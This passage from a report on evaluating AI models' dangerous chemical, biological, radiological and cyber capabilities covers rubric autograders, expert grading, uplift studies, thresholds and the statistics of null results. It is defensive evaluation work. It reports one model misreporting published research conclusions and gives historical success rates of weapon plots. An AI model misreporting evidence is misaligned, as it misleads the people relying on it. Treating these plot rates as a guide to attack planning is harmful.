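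The tasks can also be more dangerous than the finding. One conversation may reveal one piece of sensitive information, but forty well-chosen tasks could show a reader how the pieces fit together. Ackerman and colleagues restrict their full list of 117 tasks to vetted users for this reason. An organisation that can't protect such a list should keep a restricted description of the finding instead.

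A written case can still be useful for later models if it includes the number of attempts, the reason nobody turned it into a test, and a suggestion for what to try next. An expert can then spend an hour trying it on each new model. If the same behaviour appears in several models, evaluators have more incidents to compare and a better chance of defining the capability.

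## Grading open-ended answers with rubrics and language models

The chemist's forty tasks are fairly easy to grade because each procedure failed for one main reason. Experts also ask broader questions. If the chemist had asked for a complete plan to purify a product, ten colleagues might have given ten different good answers, depending on their budget, equipment and experience. To keep such a task in a formal test, evaluators need a way to score answers when there is no single correct one.

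Evaluators could turn an open-ended question into multiple choice, which a program can grade for almost nothing, but the options give away part of the answer. A beginner whose crystals won't form has no list of four possible faults, and a model that picks "too much solvent" from a list might not have named it without one. Multiple-choice tests have also become less useful as models have improved. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, after scoring mostly below experts in early 2023.

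Experts can grade open-ended answers, but slowly. At five minutes each, one model's 40 answers take just over three hours to grade. Ten models that each take the test ten times produce 4,000 answers, which take 333 hours. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* gives this grading time as the reason for having an autograder score laboratory protocols from 11 models. Evaluators can also mix formats. SecureBio's tests of an unreleased model include questions with several correct options and open-ended questions that SecureBio grades with rubrics.

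### How the Long-Form Tasks work

In December 2024, AISI published a method for grading long scientific answers. AISI wanted a test that was cheaper than an uplift study but would still indicate whether a model could help someone do scientific work. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes prompts that give a model a broad goal and ask for step-by-step instructions. A good answer is more than 3,000 tokens (fragments of words) long, about ten times the length of an ordinary test answer, and would take an expert several hours to write.

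The worked example is the harmless question of how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. A good solution puts the gene into the chloroplasts, small compartments in plant cells that have their own DNA. Petunias inherit chloroplasts from the mother plant, so pollen is unlikely to spread the gene.

AISI ran the task under several conditions. The model answered once, or revised its answer after either standard follow-up questions or criticism from a second copy of itself. It worked from memory, with web search, or with research papers that experts had chosen.

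The autograder gives each answer a whole number from 0 to 10, meant to reflect how likely the instructions are to work as written. Each level of the rubric includes all the requirements of the levels below. The autograder starts at the bottom, stops at the first level with an unmet requirement, and returns the last level that the answer completed. In the petunia example, an answer gets at least 1 if it identifies the enzyme that the pesticide disables and says to insert the gene for a resistant version into the chloroplast DNA. Higher levels require laboratory detail and advice on what to do when something goes wrong. AISI calls an answer "feasible" if it scores 5 or above, and a lower score means that the answer lacks something essential.

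On this scale, a plan missing an essential step fails, however good the rest is, so plans of very different quality can get the same low score. To distinguish them, the autograder goes through the requirements again as a flat list, with each worth 1 to 4 points, and reports the percentage of points earned as partial credit. The levels and points in the example below are invented. Both answers fail to name a vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the chloroplast.

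| Requirements | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: the right enzyme and the chloroplast DNA | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Level 2: a source for the resistant gene | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Level 3: a named vector | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Levels 4 to 8: laboratory steps in the right order | 26 | 26 | 2 |
| Levels 9 and 10: troubleshooting | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit | 50 | 36 (72%) | 12 (24%) |
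| Score out of 10 | | 2 | 2 |

If both answers had named a vector, answer A would score 8 and answer B would score 3. A user who noticed the omission and asked one more question might therefore get a feasible plan from the first model but not from the second. AISI considered measuring this directly by having a critic with access to the rubric give the model one hint at a time, and counting the hints it needed to reach a score of 10.

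Partial credit can mislead when evaluators use it alone. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) describes OpenAI's test of 750 research tasks, which adds up the points for each answer and counts 70% as a pass. Answer A would pass under that rule, although nobody could carry it out as written. LifeSciBench reports both the average share of points and the pass rate. The best model earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks.

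AISI runs its autograder ten times on each answer and reports the median, which limits the effect of one odd result. Suppose an answer that deserves a 2 gets an 8 whenever the autograder overlooks the missing vector. If this happens in 30% of runs, the median is 5 or more for about 15% of such answers; if it happens in 70% of runs, the figure is about 95%. Taking the median therefore makes occasional mistakes rarer but frequent ones almost certain. High agreement between runs is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the autograder may be repeating the same mistakes. *Rubricon* reports that one autograder agreed with itself on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, which doesn't show how many of those judgments were correct.

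To catch shared mistakes, AISI has two experts grade five randomly chosen answers per task from those that the autograder called feasible.

### Why the experts disagreed with the autograder

In the 2024 petunia results, the autograder rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with 61%. Experts then graded a small sample of the answers rated feasible and lowered the scores of more than 70% of that sample.

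It is tempting to conclude that only 30% of the 86%, or about 26% of o1-preview's answers, were really feasible. The correct calculation is

F = a × p + (1 − a) × q

where F is the share of answers that experts would call feasible, a is the share that the autograder passed, p is the share of those that experts would also pass, and q is the share of rejected answers that experts would pass. Only a is known, at 0.86. The experts' figure does not supply p, because it covers answers from several models and counts every reduction in score, including one from 8 to 6 that leaves an answer feasible. Nor is there any evidence about q, since AISI's procedure sends experts only answers that the autograder has passed.

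Simple multiplication assumes that p is 0.3 and q is zero. If half of the lowered answers had stayed at 5 or above, p would be 0.65. If experts would also have passed a third of the rejected answers, F would be about 61%. The sample was probably also too small for a precise estimate. If experts had lowered the scores of four of five answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of lowered scores would run from 28% to 99%.

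Checking only the answers that passed also makes an autograder look more lenient than it is. An autograder that makes random errors will pass some bad answers and reject some good ones, but this check can find only the bad answers that passed. AISI could get a fairer estimate by having experts grade a random sample of one model's passing and failing answers.

The disagreement in the petunia task, however, had an identifiable cause. Many answers proposed a generic chloroplast vector, but the rubric required a named one. The experts followed the rubric closely and marked these answers down, while the autograder often did not.

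Pencharz and colleagues suggest two revisions. If the experts decide that a plan can work without naming the vector, AISI can delete the requirement to name it. If they consider the name essential, the rubric should state that a generic vector is wrong. The first change would raise some scores and the second would lower others, so evaluators would need to regrade older models' answers before comparing them with new ones. They should also test the revised wording on answers that weren't used to revise it.

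AISI found such problems hard to foresee because they tended to appear when newer models wrote more detailed answers. Its autograder's scores correlated strongly with experts' scores only after several rounds of changes to the rubric and grading prompt, and little of that work carried over to other tasks. The rubric has to list every valid approach, or the autograder will give a good but unexpected answer a low score. The autograder also occasionally credited an answer with information it did not contain. Because only a few experts had helped set the feasibility line, even perfect grading would have reproduced the views of a small group.

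### Tasks in the words of real users

AISI also planned to make the prompts more realistic by taking the wording of tasks from questions participants had asked in its uplift studies. It would draw follow-up questions from the same conversations, for example when someone lacked a chemical for one step or sent a photograph of a petri dish, and experts would write a solution for each.

AISI has carried out something close to the second part. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes follow-up questions with images that build on the Long-Form Tasks and deal with problems a novice would meet in the laboratory, such as contamination. These questions have expert baselines, which the petunia task lacked. AISI says their wording imitates a novice's but does not claim to have taken it from real conversations. By late October 2026, AISI had published no post presented as a follow-up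 to the method, so there is no public confirmation that it has used participants' own words. Its other improvements include a second grading model and laboratory trials of selected plans, though such trials don't show whether a novice could follow those plans.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on the unaltered first messages from 178 sessions on K-Dense Web, a service whose AI agents do scientific work. These requests are often vague, like a beginner's, and have no reference answers.

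*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) started instead from changes that scientists had made to published laboratory protocols. The rubric for each task is based on what a scientist changed and the later steps that the change affected, which gives graders more information than a user's request would. The scientist's change may be only one of several good solutions, though, so the rubric writers have to avoid penalising the others.

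### The expert-graded pilot in biology

In the pilot of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, 15 experts in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations graded 942 responses from one openly available model. Each expert received roughly 200 to 400 responses, so between three and six experts graded each response on average. At five minutes per response, each expert would have needed between 17 and 33 hours.

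Ackerman and colleagues used the same five scales for every prompt instead of writing a rubric for each one. Most of the scales have written descriptions of their points. On the completeness scale, for example, a 6 means an answer has most of the relevant steps but still needs several more, while an 8 means it has every essential step.

| Scale | Mean | Share scoring 6 or more | Share scoring 8 or more |
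|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0–10) | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness (0–10) | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard if made public (0–10) | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| Novelty (0–5) | 1.62 | | |
| Likelihood that a user would accept the answer (0–100) | 80.97 | | |

The model was usually accurate but often left things out. Only 10.0% of its responses scored at least 6 on each of accuracy, completeness and hazard, and 1.0% scored at least 8 on all three. A test of accuracy alone would have made the model look much more helpful to an attacker. The experts also thought users would accept most of the answers, although only 13% contained every essential step. Many users might therefore settle for a plan that would not work.

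A looser measure counts responses that were either hazardous or both accurate and complete. Its published results are inconsistent, because the overall share at the lower threshold is 47.6% but the share in each of the nine categories is above 75%. That is impossible if both use the same definition, so the category figures were probably calculated with a different rule.

Ackerman and colleagues report no measure of agreement between the experts. They took the median score for each response, discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from it, and recalculated the median. If four experts scored an answer 8, 8, 7 and 2 for accuracy, the median would be 7.5 and the 2 would be discarded. The expert who gave the 2 might have misread the answer, or might have been the only one to notice a serious error. This step changed the medians by less than 2%, so it hardly affected the main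 results. But a stable median doesn't show that the experts agreed, and the number of discarded scores would have helped show how often they disagreed.

AISI's method shows that an autograder can handle open-ended prompts if somebody first writes a rubric for each one, although Ackerman and colleagues say that such prompts rule out automated grading. Their benchmark would need 1,010 descriptions of good answers to dangerous questions, which would be hazardous in themselves. Expert graders don't have to write that knowledge down, and they can recognise a sound approach that no rubric writer foresaw. But another 15 experts might grade the next model more strictly, and its score would fall even if its answers were just as good.

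### How closely autograders match experts

Experts often disagree, which limits how well any autograder can match them. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional fields outside laboratory science, two experts reached a kappa of 0.59 with each other, and the best autograders reached about 0.60 with the experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an autograder that compared research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. That comparison used only ten pairs of reports, and the experts' 58% agreement is a low standard for judging an autograder.

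Agreement rates can also hide a bias. Suppose an expert marks an answer as meeting 50 of 100 criteria. A second expert disagrees on 20 criteria, ten in each direction, so the total is still 50. An autograder also differs from the first expert on 20 criteria, but it marks all 20 as met when the expert did not, so its total is 70. Both agree with the first expert on 80% of the criteria, but only the autograder's score is 20 points too high.

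AISI's researchers have developed a statistical method for telling these cases apart. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, estimate the quality that a grader sees in an answer as

φ = β₀ + β₁X

where X is +1 for the autograder and −1 for a human. If β₁ is clearly above zero, the autograder is more lenient, and the gap between the two graders is 2β₁. Evaluators can add terms to test whether an autograder favours long answers or its own output. The second check would be useful for BenchBench-Protocol, where GPT-5.6 Terra graded nine models including itself. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data, so their results say nothing about how accurate real autograders are.

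The direction of the bias varies from test to test. AISI's autograder was too lenient about petunia vectors, but the three autograders in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were stricter than experts about whether research plans met rubric items. Evaluators therefore need expert grades for their own tasks, because subtracting a fixed amount from every autograder's score won't correct the bias.

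*LabCompiler* (2026) describes one way to collect them. One of its tasks, repairing laboratory protocols, is similar to the chemist's test and is scored from 0 to 2 points per answer. Two experts independently graded a 30% sample of the answers using the autograders' rubric, and the researchers combined the experts' scores the same way as the autograders'. Evaluators who do this should compare individual answers as well as totals, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total. Close totals are adequate for comparing models' average scores, but less adequate for deciding whether a particular plan would work.

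Rubrics usually make autograders more accurate. RAND tested autograder designs on four sets of open-ended tasks, including biology, and found that giving the autograder a single rubric reduced its error by 9 to 25 percentage points. With the rubric, it did about as well as a small group of human graders, though they were not experts.

The form of the rubric also affects how well autograders agree with people. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) measures this agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was either met or not met, and about 0.2 lower when graders could also give partial credit. Some of that drop is expected because three options leave more room for disagreement than two. Even with two options, agreement was at least 0.12 to 0.17 below the best agreement between people. LifeSciBench's rules for rubric writers similarly say that each criterion should cover one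 claim and that a grader should be able to judge it from the answer alone. For example, "suggests boiling off some of the solvent" is a better criterion than "gives helpful advice".

A rubric that is clearer to autograders doesn't necessarily make them agree more with experts. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a fixed checklist raised the correlation between autograders' scores from 0.35 to 0.82, but nobody had yet compared those scores with experts'. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the parts of rubrics on which autograders disagreed most. Across three sets of tasks, they found no reliable improvement in agreement with human graders, even where the autograders agreed more with each other. Autograders can all misread a requirement in the same way. In the petunia case, only the experts could judge whether a generic vector was good enough.

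The choice of autograder seems to matter little when answers are clearly right or wrong. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small and large models gave nearly the same scores when they had a rubric, mostly because the rubric contained the official answer. But long scientific plans often have no official answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) finds that autograders were 96.5% accurate on average, but two that differed only in their underlying model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items. More detailed grading prompts also made autograders stricter. Evaluators who change the grading model or prompt between tests could therefore mistake a change in grading for a change in the tested model's ability.

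Answers near a feasibility line are often ambiguous. In K-Bench, three autograders scored 1,602 pieces of work on a scale where 8 out of 10 meant that a scientist would accept the work after minor edits. The autograders ranked the nine models in largely the same order but differed in how high they scored them. Depending on the autograder, zero, one or two models averaged 8 or more.

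## Setting thresholds and deciding what a result means

K-Bench's threshold of 8 out of 10 is based on what a scientist would accept. A threshold for a dangerous capability is harder to justify, because the developer has to explain why a model that scores just above it needs new safeguards when one that scores just below it does not.

Companies' published policies rarely explain this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, but it is unclear what would count as a violation.

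### Four ways to place a threshold

The simplest threshold is expert performance. The chemist's evaluators set theirs at 48 because ten working chemists averaged that score, and a beginner using a model that scored as well would get advice close to a chemist's. But an average from only ten people is imprecise. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10, the true average for chemists like them could be from about 41 to 55, so a model that scores 52 might be better or worse than a typical chemist. The test also covers only one skill.

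Evaluators who measure uplift can instead require a minimum gain over a baseline, which is closer to the real concern than the model's own score. But whether a gain looks large depends on whether evaluators express it as a ratio or a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that should worry evaluators. Suppose one model raises novices' success rate from 2% to 10%, and another raises it from 40% to 80%. Only the first model meets a threshold of a fivefold gain, and only the second meets a threshold of 10 percentage points.

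A threshold can also come from historical data. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers used a database of past plots to calculate how often plotters went on to use a weapon. They did so in about 55% of chemical plots (214 of 387), 26% of biological plots (23 of 89) and 7% of radiological plots (3 of 42). If experts expect plans made with a model to succeed more often than past plots of the same type, the model may be giving people an advantage that earlier plotters lacked.

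This method's weakness is that it compares real outcomes with experts' guesses about a document. It also sets the lowest threshold for the types of attack that have failed most often, so an estimated success rate of 11% counts as high for a radiological plan but low for a chemical one. Three successes in 42 plots are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 19.5%.

Developers can also have people read the whole record, including scores, graded plans and experts' reports, and judge whether it fits a written description of the danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of the rare experts needed to develop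 a new one. People who read the whole record can weigh things that scores miss, such as a single mistake that would make an otherwise excellent plan fail. But outsiders can't tell in advance what evidence would change the verdict.

### Amazon's study

Gupta and colleagues combined several kinds of threshold in a test of an unreleased model. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. Except in the nuclear domain, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant science but could not have a degree in it. The study reports 527 participants, although the groups listed in its results add up to 531.

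Each participant wrote a plan for an assigned scenario in one of the four domains. One group worked for six hours with an ordinary search engine, and another had the model from the start. A *crossover group* worked without the model on the first day, then spent four hours on a second day revising its plans with the model.

The researchers compared plans written with the model from the start to all the plans written without it. They also compared the crossover group's revised plans to its original ones.

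Sixty-seven experts graded the plans. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations scored each plan, and another expert joined them when their scores were far apart. None of the graders knew which plans had involved the model, and facilitators removed any remarks about its help to keep the grading blind.

The model showed *material uplift* in a domain if at least one measure of plan quality improved enough in both comparisons. Each gain had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of the measure's range, or 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. The size requirement rules out trivial gains, which can be statistically significant in a very large study.

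If a model's true gain is exactly 10% of the range, the measured gain in each comparison will fall short about half the time. If the two comparisons were independent, such a model would reach 10% in both only about a quarter of the time. The actual figure is probably somewhat higher, because both comparisons use the crossover group's original plans and a model can pass on any of several measures. Even so, a study with this rule could easily miss a gain of the size its designers cared about.

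| Domain | Output that experts rated expert-level | Estimated chance that a plan would succeed in delivery | Threshold from past cases | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The radiological estimate of 23% is above the whole range of 1.5% to 19.5%, so the small number of past plots does not explain why that domain passed. But the same estimate would have failed by a wide margin against the chemical threshold.

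### Why expert-level output may bring no uplift

Experts also rated the model's output against the standard of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The model passed this criterion if at least 10% of its output reached that standard, and it passed in all four domains. Yet only the radiological domain showed material uplift. The chemical and radiological ratings were almost the same, at 69% and 68%, so output quality can't explain why only one of these two domains showed uplift.

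Both results can be true because they measure different things. The ratings describe the help people received, while uplift is the difference in score between their plans and those of people who had only a search engine. Suppose plans average 6 out of 10 with a search engine and 6.5 with the model. Much of the model's advice may be as good as an expert's, but the gain is only half of the required point. People may have been able to find equally good advice online, they may not have known how to use the model's advice, or the model may have helped most with parts of the plan they could already do.

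The study can't show which explanation is right, because experts rated only the plans made with the model on the expertise scale. Nobody knows how many of the search-engine plans would have reached the same level. Gupta and colleagues conclude that we should now expect expert-level instruction from such a model, and that its presence doesn't distinguish one domain's risk from another's.

The 10% cut-off for expert-level output and the 70% cut-off for the share of plans with detailed technical instructions from the model both came from discussion with experts. If the experts had suggested 30% instead of 10%, the biological and nuclear domains would have failed the test of expertise. The 70% cut-off mattered less, since all four domains scored at least 96%. The researchers identified technical instructions by looking for one word from a list that included "steps" and "procedure" and one from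 a list that included "gram" and "liter", so harmless instructions, such as a bread recipe, could also count.

The paper is also inconsistent about the 70% threshold. In the text, it applies to technical instructions, while the reliability of the plans is judged by thresholds from past cases. But a note under the results table applies the 70% threshold to reliability. The note is probably a mistake, because the same table marks the radiological domain as having passed, even though no domain came near 70% on reliability.

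The account of the radiological result has a more important gap. The rule required plans to improve in both comparisons, but the text describes a significant gain only for plans written with the model from the start. Technical experts gave these plans an average 28% chance of delivery, compared with 17% for the revised plans. People who already had a plan may have been reluctant to abandon it, even when the model could have helped them write a better one.

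In response, Amazon trained the model on adversarial examples from the radiological domain and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test.

### A null result and the burden of proof

Earlier studies were much smaller. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The models dated from the summer of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 0.94 between the quality of plans made with and without a model, so the teams with a model did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). An alarming answer from the model would have affected this result only if it had improved a team's finished plan.

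The exercise is weak evidence that those models were harmless. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, each condition had four to six teams. With five teams per condition, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about two standard deviations, which is very large. The p-value means that if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in 64% of such studies, not that there is a 64% chance that the models made no difference.

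Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest gain that would matter. When researchers find no significant difference, they should test whether they can rule out a gain of that size. Many studies skip this test, although it can change the conclusion.

Suppose a study finds a gain of 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 18, and the threshold is a gain of 10. A developer that waits for proof of a 10-point gain will do nothing, while one that acts unless it can rule out such a gain will add safeguards. OpenAI took the second, more cautious approach with ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it on plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could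 not rule out that the model had reached the level of danger called ASL-3, so it released Opus 4 with the safeguards for that level.

Small studies can also produce different results for the same model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Vaccaro and colleagues list a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 from the model's system card and a ratio of 1.5, which was not significant, from a later Anthropic card. The model would have exceeded a threshold of 2 in the first study but not in the second.

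### When experts disagree with each other or with the scores

On average, Amazon's technical experts gave the biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while its operational experts gave them 19.6%. The researchers used the lower figure, which put the plans below the 4% threshold. The average of the two figures, about 11%, would have put them well above it. There is a good argument for the lower figure, because a plan that fails for technical reasons fails however well the plotters avoid the police. But both groups were estimating the entire plan's chance of success, and using the lower figure always favours the less worried group. The choice did not change the overall verdict on biology, because the domain also failed on material uplift.

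In other cases, experts' findings have outweighed the scores. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that within a year Claude went from below the level of world-class virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test to comfortably above it. In a small study, novices with the model also did somewhat better than those without it. Some of the experts who probed the model noticed that its knowledge of certain stages of developing a weapon had increased, while others thought its plans had too many critical failures to work. Even the best plan by a participant with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Because of these mistakes, Anthropic concluded in March 2025 that its models could not reliably guide a novice.

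The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 was similarly mixed in September 2026. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average. Its average performance on an RNA sequence design task was better than that of three-quarters of the 57 people who had attempted it.

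The experts who probed Mythos 5.1 were less impressed. Two chemistry experts rated its help 3 on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, which means it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. A third gave it 0. The average would be 2, which none of them gave. The biologists' median was also 2. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It decided against CB-2 because of weaknesses that people had found while working with the model. The model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported the conclusions of published research, and gave estimates without stated uncertainty. Anthropic describes its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for this decision.

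One exercise with Mythos 5.1 provided some evidence for the opposite conclusion, that the model can make up for missing expertise. Biologists worked with language model specialists to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of general microbiologists from that of plant disease specialists, and the best team of generalists beat a team of specialists on every measure. However, there were only five teams. Anthropic also says that its red teamers used a version without safeguards, in which the weaknesses were probably more pronounced, and that this modestly reduces its confidence.

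Anthropic had also found the previous model in the series, Claude Mythos 5, difficult to classify. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 in September, because that model still had several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026). All three models nevertheless got stricter biological safeguards than weaker models had, so Anthropic didn't need to settle the CB-2 question before taking some precautions.

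The definition of the threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. A developer may have good reasons for such a change, but two models with the same verdict may then have been judged by different standards.

Claude Mythos 5.2 scored higher on Anthropic's tests in November, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. In two exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but fairly asks what higher number would have changed it. If Anthropic stated in advance that a feasibility score of, say, 6 would lead it to reconsider, outsiders could check whether it did.

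OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra was more straightforward, because the tests and the experts supported the same conclusion. Before the model's release, OpenAI said that, based on recent evaluations and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then classified Astra as its first model at that level. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI added restrictions, including stricter isolation and encrypted copies of the model. It has not said how much weight it gave the experts' views, so readers can't tell whether the test scores alone would have led to the same classification.

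### Metrics without a baseline

Vaccaro and colleagues are particularly concerned about missing baselines when evaluators turn red teamers' observations into metrics. Anthropic's uplift scale is an example. A score of 0 means the model gave no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search, so each expert has to imagine what a search would have found. An expert who knows the literature well may overestimate what a beginner could find in it. The participants who said they could not have finished without Mythos 5.2 were also guessing, because they had not tried the task without it.

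Even Amazon's study, which has about 356 plans that people wrote without the model, lacks a baseline for revising a plan without it. The crossover group's second versions may have improved because of the model or because participants had four more hours and a fresh look at their work. A group that spent the second day revising with only a search engine would have separated these effects.

People usually reply that baselines are slow and expensive, and the figures from Amazon's study support this. Participants spent about 3,900 hours writing and revising roughly 700 plans. Each plan received at least four expert reviews, for a total of more than 2,800. At half an hour each, those reviews would have taken more than 1,400 hours. Gupta and colleagues describe the cost of expert grading as a significant limit on such studies and suggest that AI models could give preliminary scores for experts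 to check.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a large study can take months while new models appear much more often. They propose predicting uplift from cheaper tests with an equation of the form

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where each B is a model's score on a benchmark and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from earlier studies with people. A developer would run a new human study only as an occasional check, or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold.

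There is not yet enough data to predict uplift reliably from benchmark scores. The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list provide only nine uplift ratios, from five sources that used different tasks and scoring methods. If researchers used nine such results to estimate weights for even three or four benchmarks, they could not trust the predictions, especially for a model more capable than any in the data.

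Reusing the plans that people wrote without a model would be more practical. Amazon could keep its 356 plans and recruit only about 175 new participants to write plans from scratch with the next model. This would work as long as the tasks stayed the same and search engines had not become much more helpful. Experts would also have to regrade some of the old plans alongside the new ones to keep the grading consistent.

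## What is lost between an observation and a score, and how to detect it

The chemist's evaluators should keep their conversations, just as Amazon has to keep its old plans if it wants to reuse them. A score of 52 out of 80 leaves out most of what happened during the week of probing, and someone has to go back to the original material to find out whether the omissions matter.

### Six losses and a check for each

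A formal test often gives the model a single chance to answer. The model's first guess about the chemist's crystals was wrong, so such a test would have recorded a failure. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to choose the next step. The best two agents met about 41% of the criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to do better. Experts give such hints in conversation without thinking about it. To see how much the lack of conversation matters, evaluators comparing an old and a new model can take 20 tasks that each model failed and let an expert give one hint per task. If the old model then solves 4 and the new one 14, the new model is much more useful in conversation than its score suggests.

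Experts also use knowledge they never write down. A chemist may judge a procedure partly by the look of the liquid but not think to put this in the rubric. Choosing tidy material for a test also loses information. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) warns that tests built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, where experiments fail and observations conflict. To check for criteria missing from the rubric, evaluators can show several experts ten answers with the same score and ask which would help most in the lab. If the experts independently pick the same answers, they are probably using such a criterion.

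The reason an expert found a result concerning can also be lost. The chemist wrote down the model's advice because a beginner would normally need a supervisor for it, but someone who sees only the forty tasks may treat any rise in the score as a rise in danger. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight test suites that people cite in support of releasing a model. One of them, XSTest, uses 250 harmless prompts to measure how often a model wrongly refuses, which is little evidence of how much harm the model could do. To detect this loss, evaluators can show the tasks to an expert who doesn't know where they came from and ask what a model with a high score would allow somebody to do. If the answer differs from the reason in the original record, the tasks no longer reflect the original concern.

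Evaluators deliberately withhold some details for security. AISI sensibly withholds its high-risk tasks, but its published account of laboratory studies with novices also omits the number of participants, which rarely needs protection. When evaluators replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones, people with access to both sets can run them on the same five or six models to check the replacements. If the two sets rank the models differently, the harmless tasks probably measure something else.

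Averages hide rare but severe events. If experts rate 399 answers 1 out of 10 for severity and one answer 10, the mean is 1.02. Counts can also be hard to interpret if they count prompts instead of answers. In 2023 Anthropic sampled five answers from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts, and reported that four prompts had produced at least one answer more harmful than a standard refusal. As Kaur points out, this doesn't give the rate per answer. Anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 answers could have been harmful. Evaluators should publish the total number of answers and the number at each level of severity, and have an expert read all the most severe ones.

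Some findings never reach the test because nobody knows how to score them. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues at AISI and Meridian Labs, 2026) gives scientific research as an example. People disagree about what good science is, and a finished paper can conceal invented data or citations. Evaluators can detect this loss by recording what happened to every finding. Suppose 30 of 60 findings became tasks, but only 2 of the 12 that experts had rated most severe. If severity had played no part in the selection, about 6 of the 12 would have become tasks. The evaluators should revisit the 10 missing findings and at least keep them as written cases.

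### What a clean result can prove

If evaluators ask a model 300 separate questions and see no dangerous answer, the model may still give one occasionally. A model that gives dangerous answers 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of giving none in 300 questions. The clean result rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 0.5%, a million such questions from users would produce about 5,000 dangerous answers.

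Kaur calculates how many prompts evaluators would need for a clean result to be informative. The table gives two standards. The looser one requires that a model that gives dangerous answers at the stated rate have less than a 5% chance of giving none during the test. The stricter one requires a clean result to shift the odds between the stated rate and half that rate by a factor of ten.

| True rate of dangerous answers | Prompts for the looser standard | Prompts for the stricter standard |
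|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
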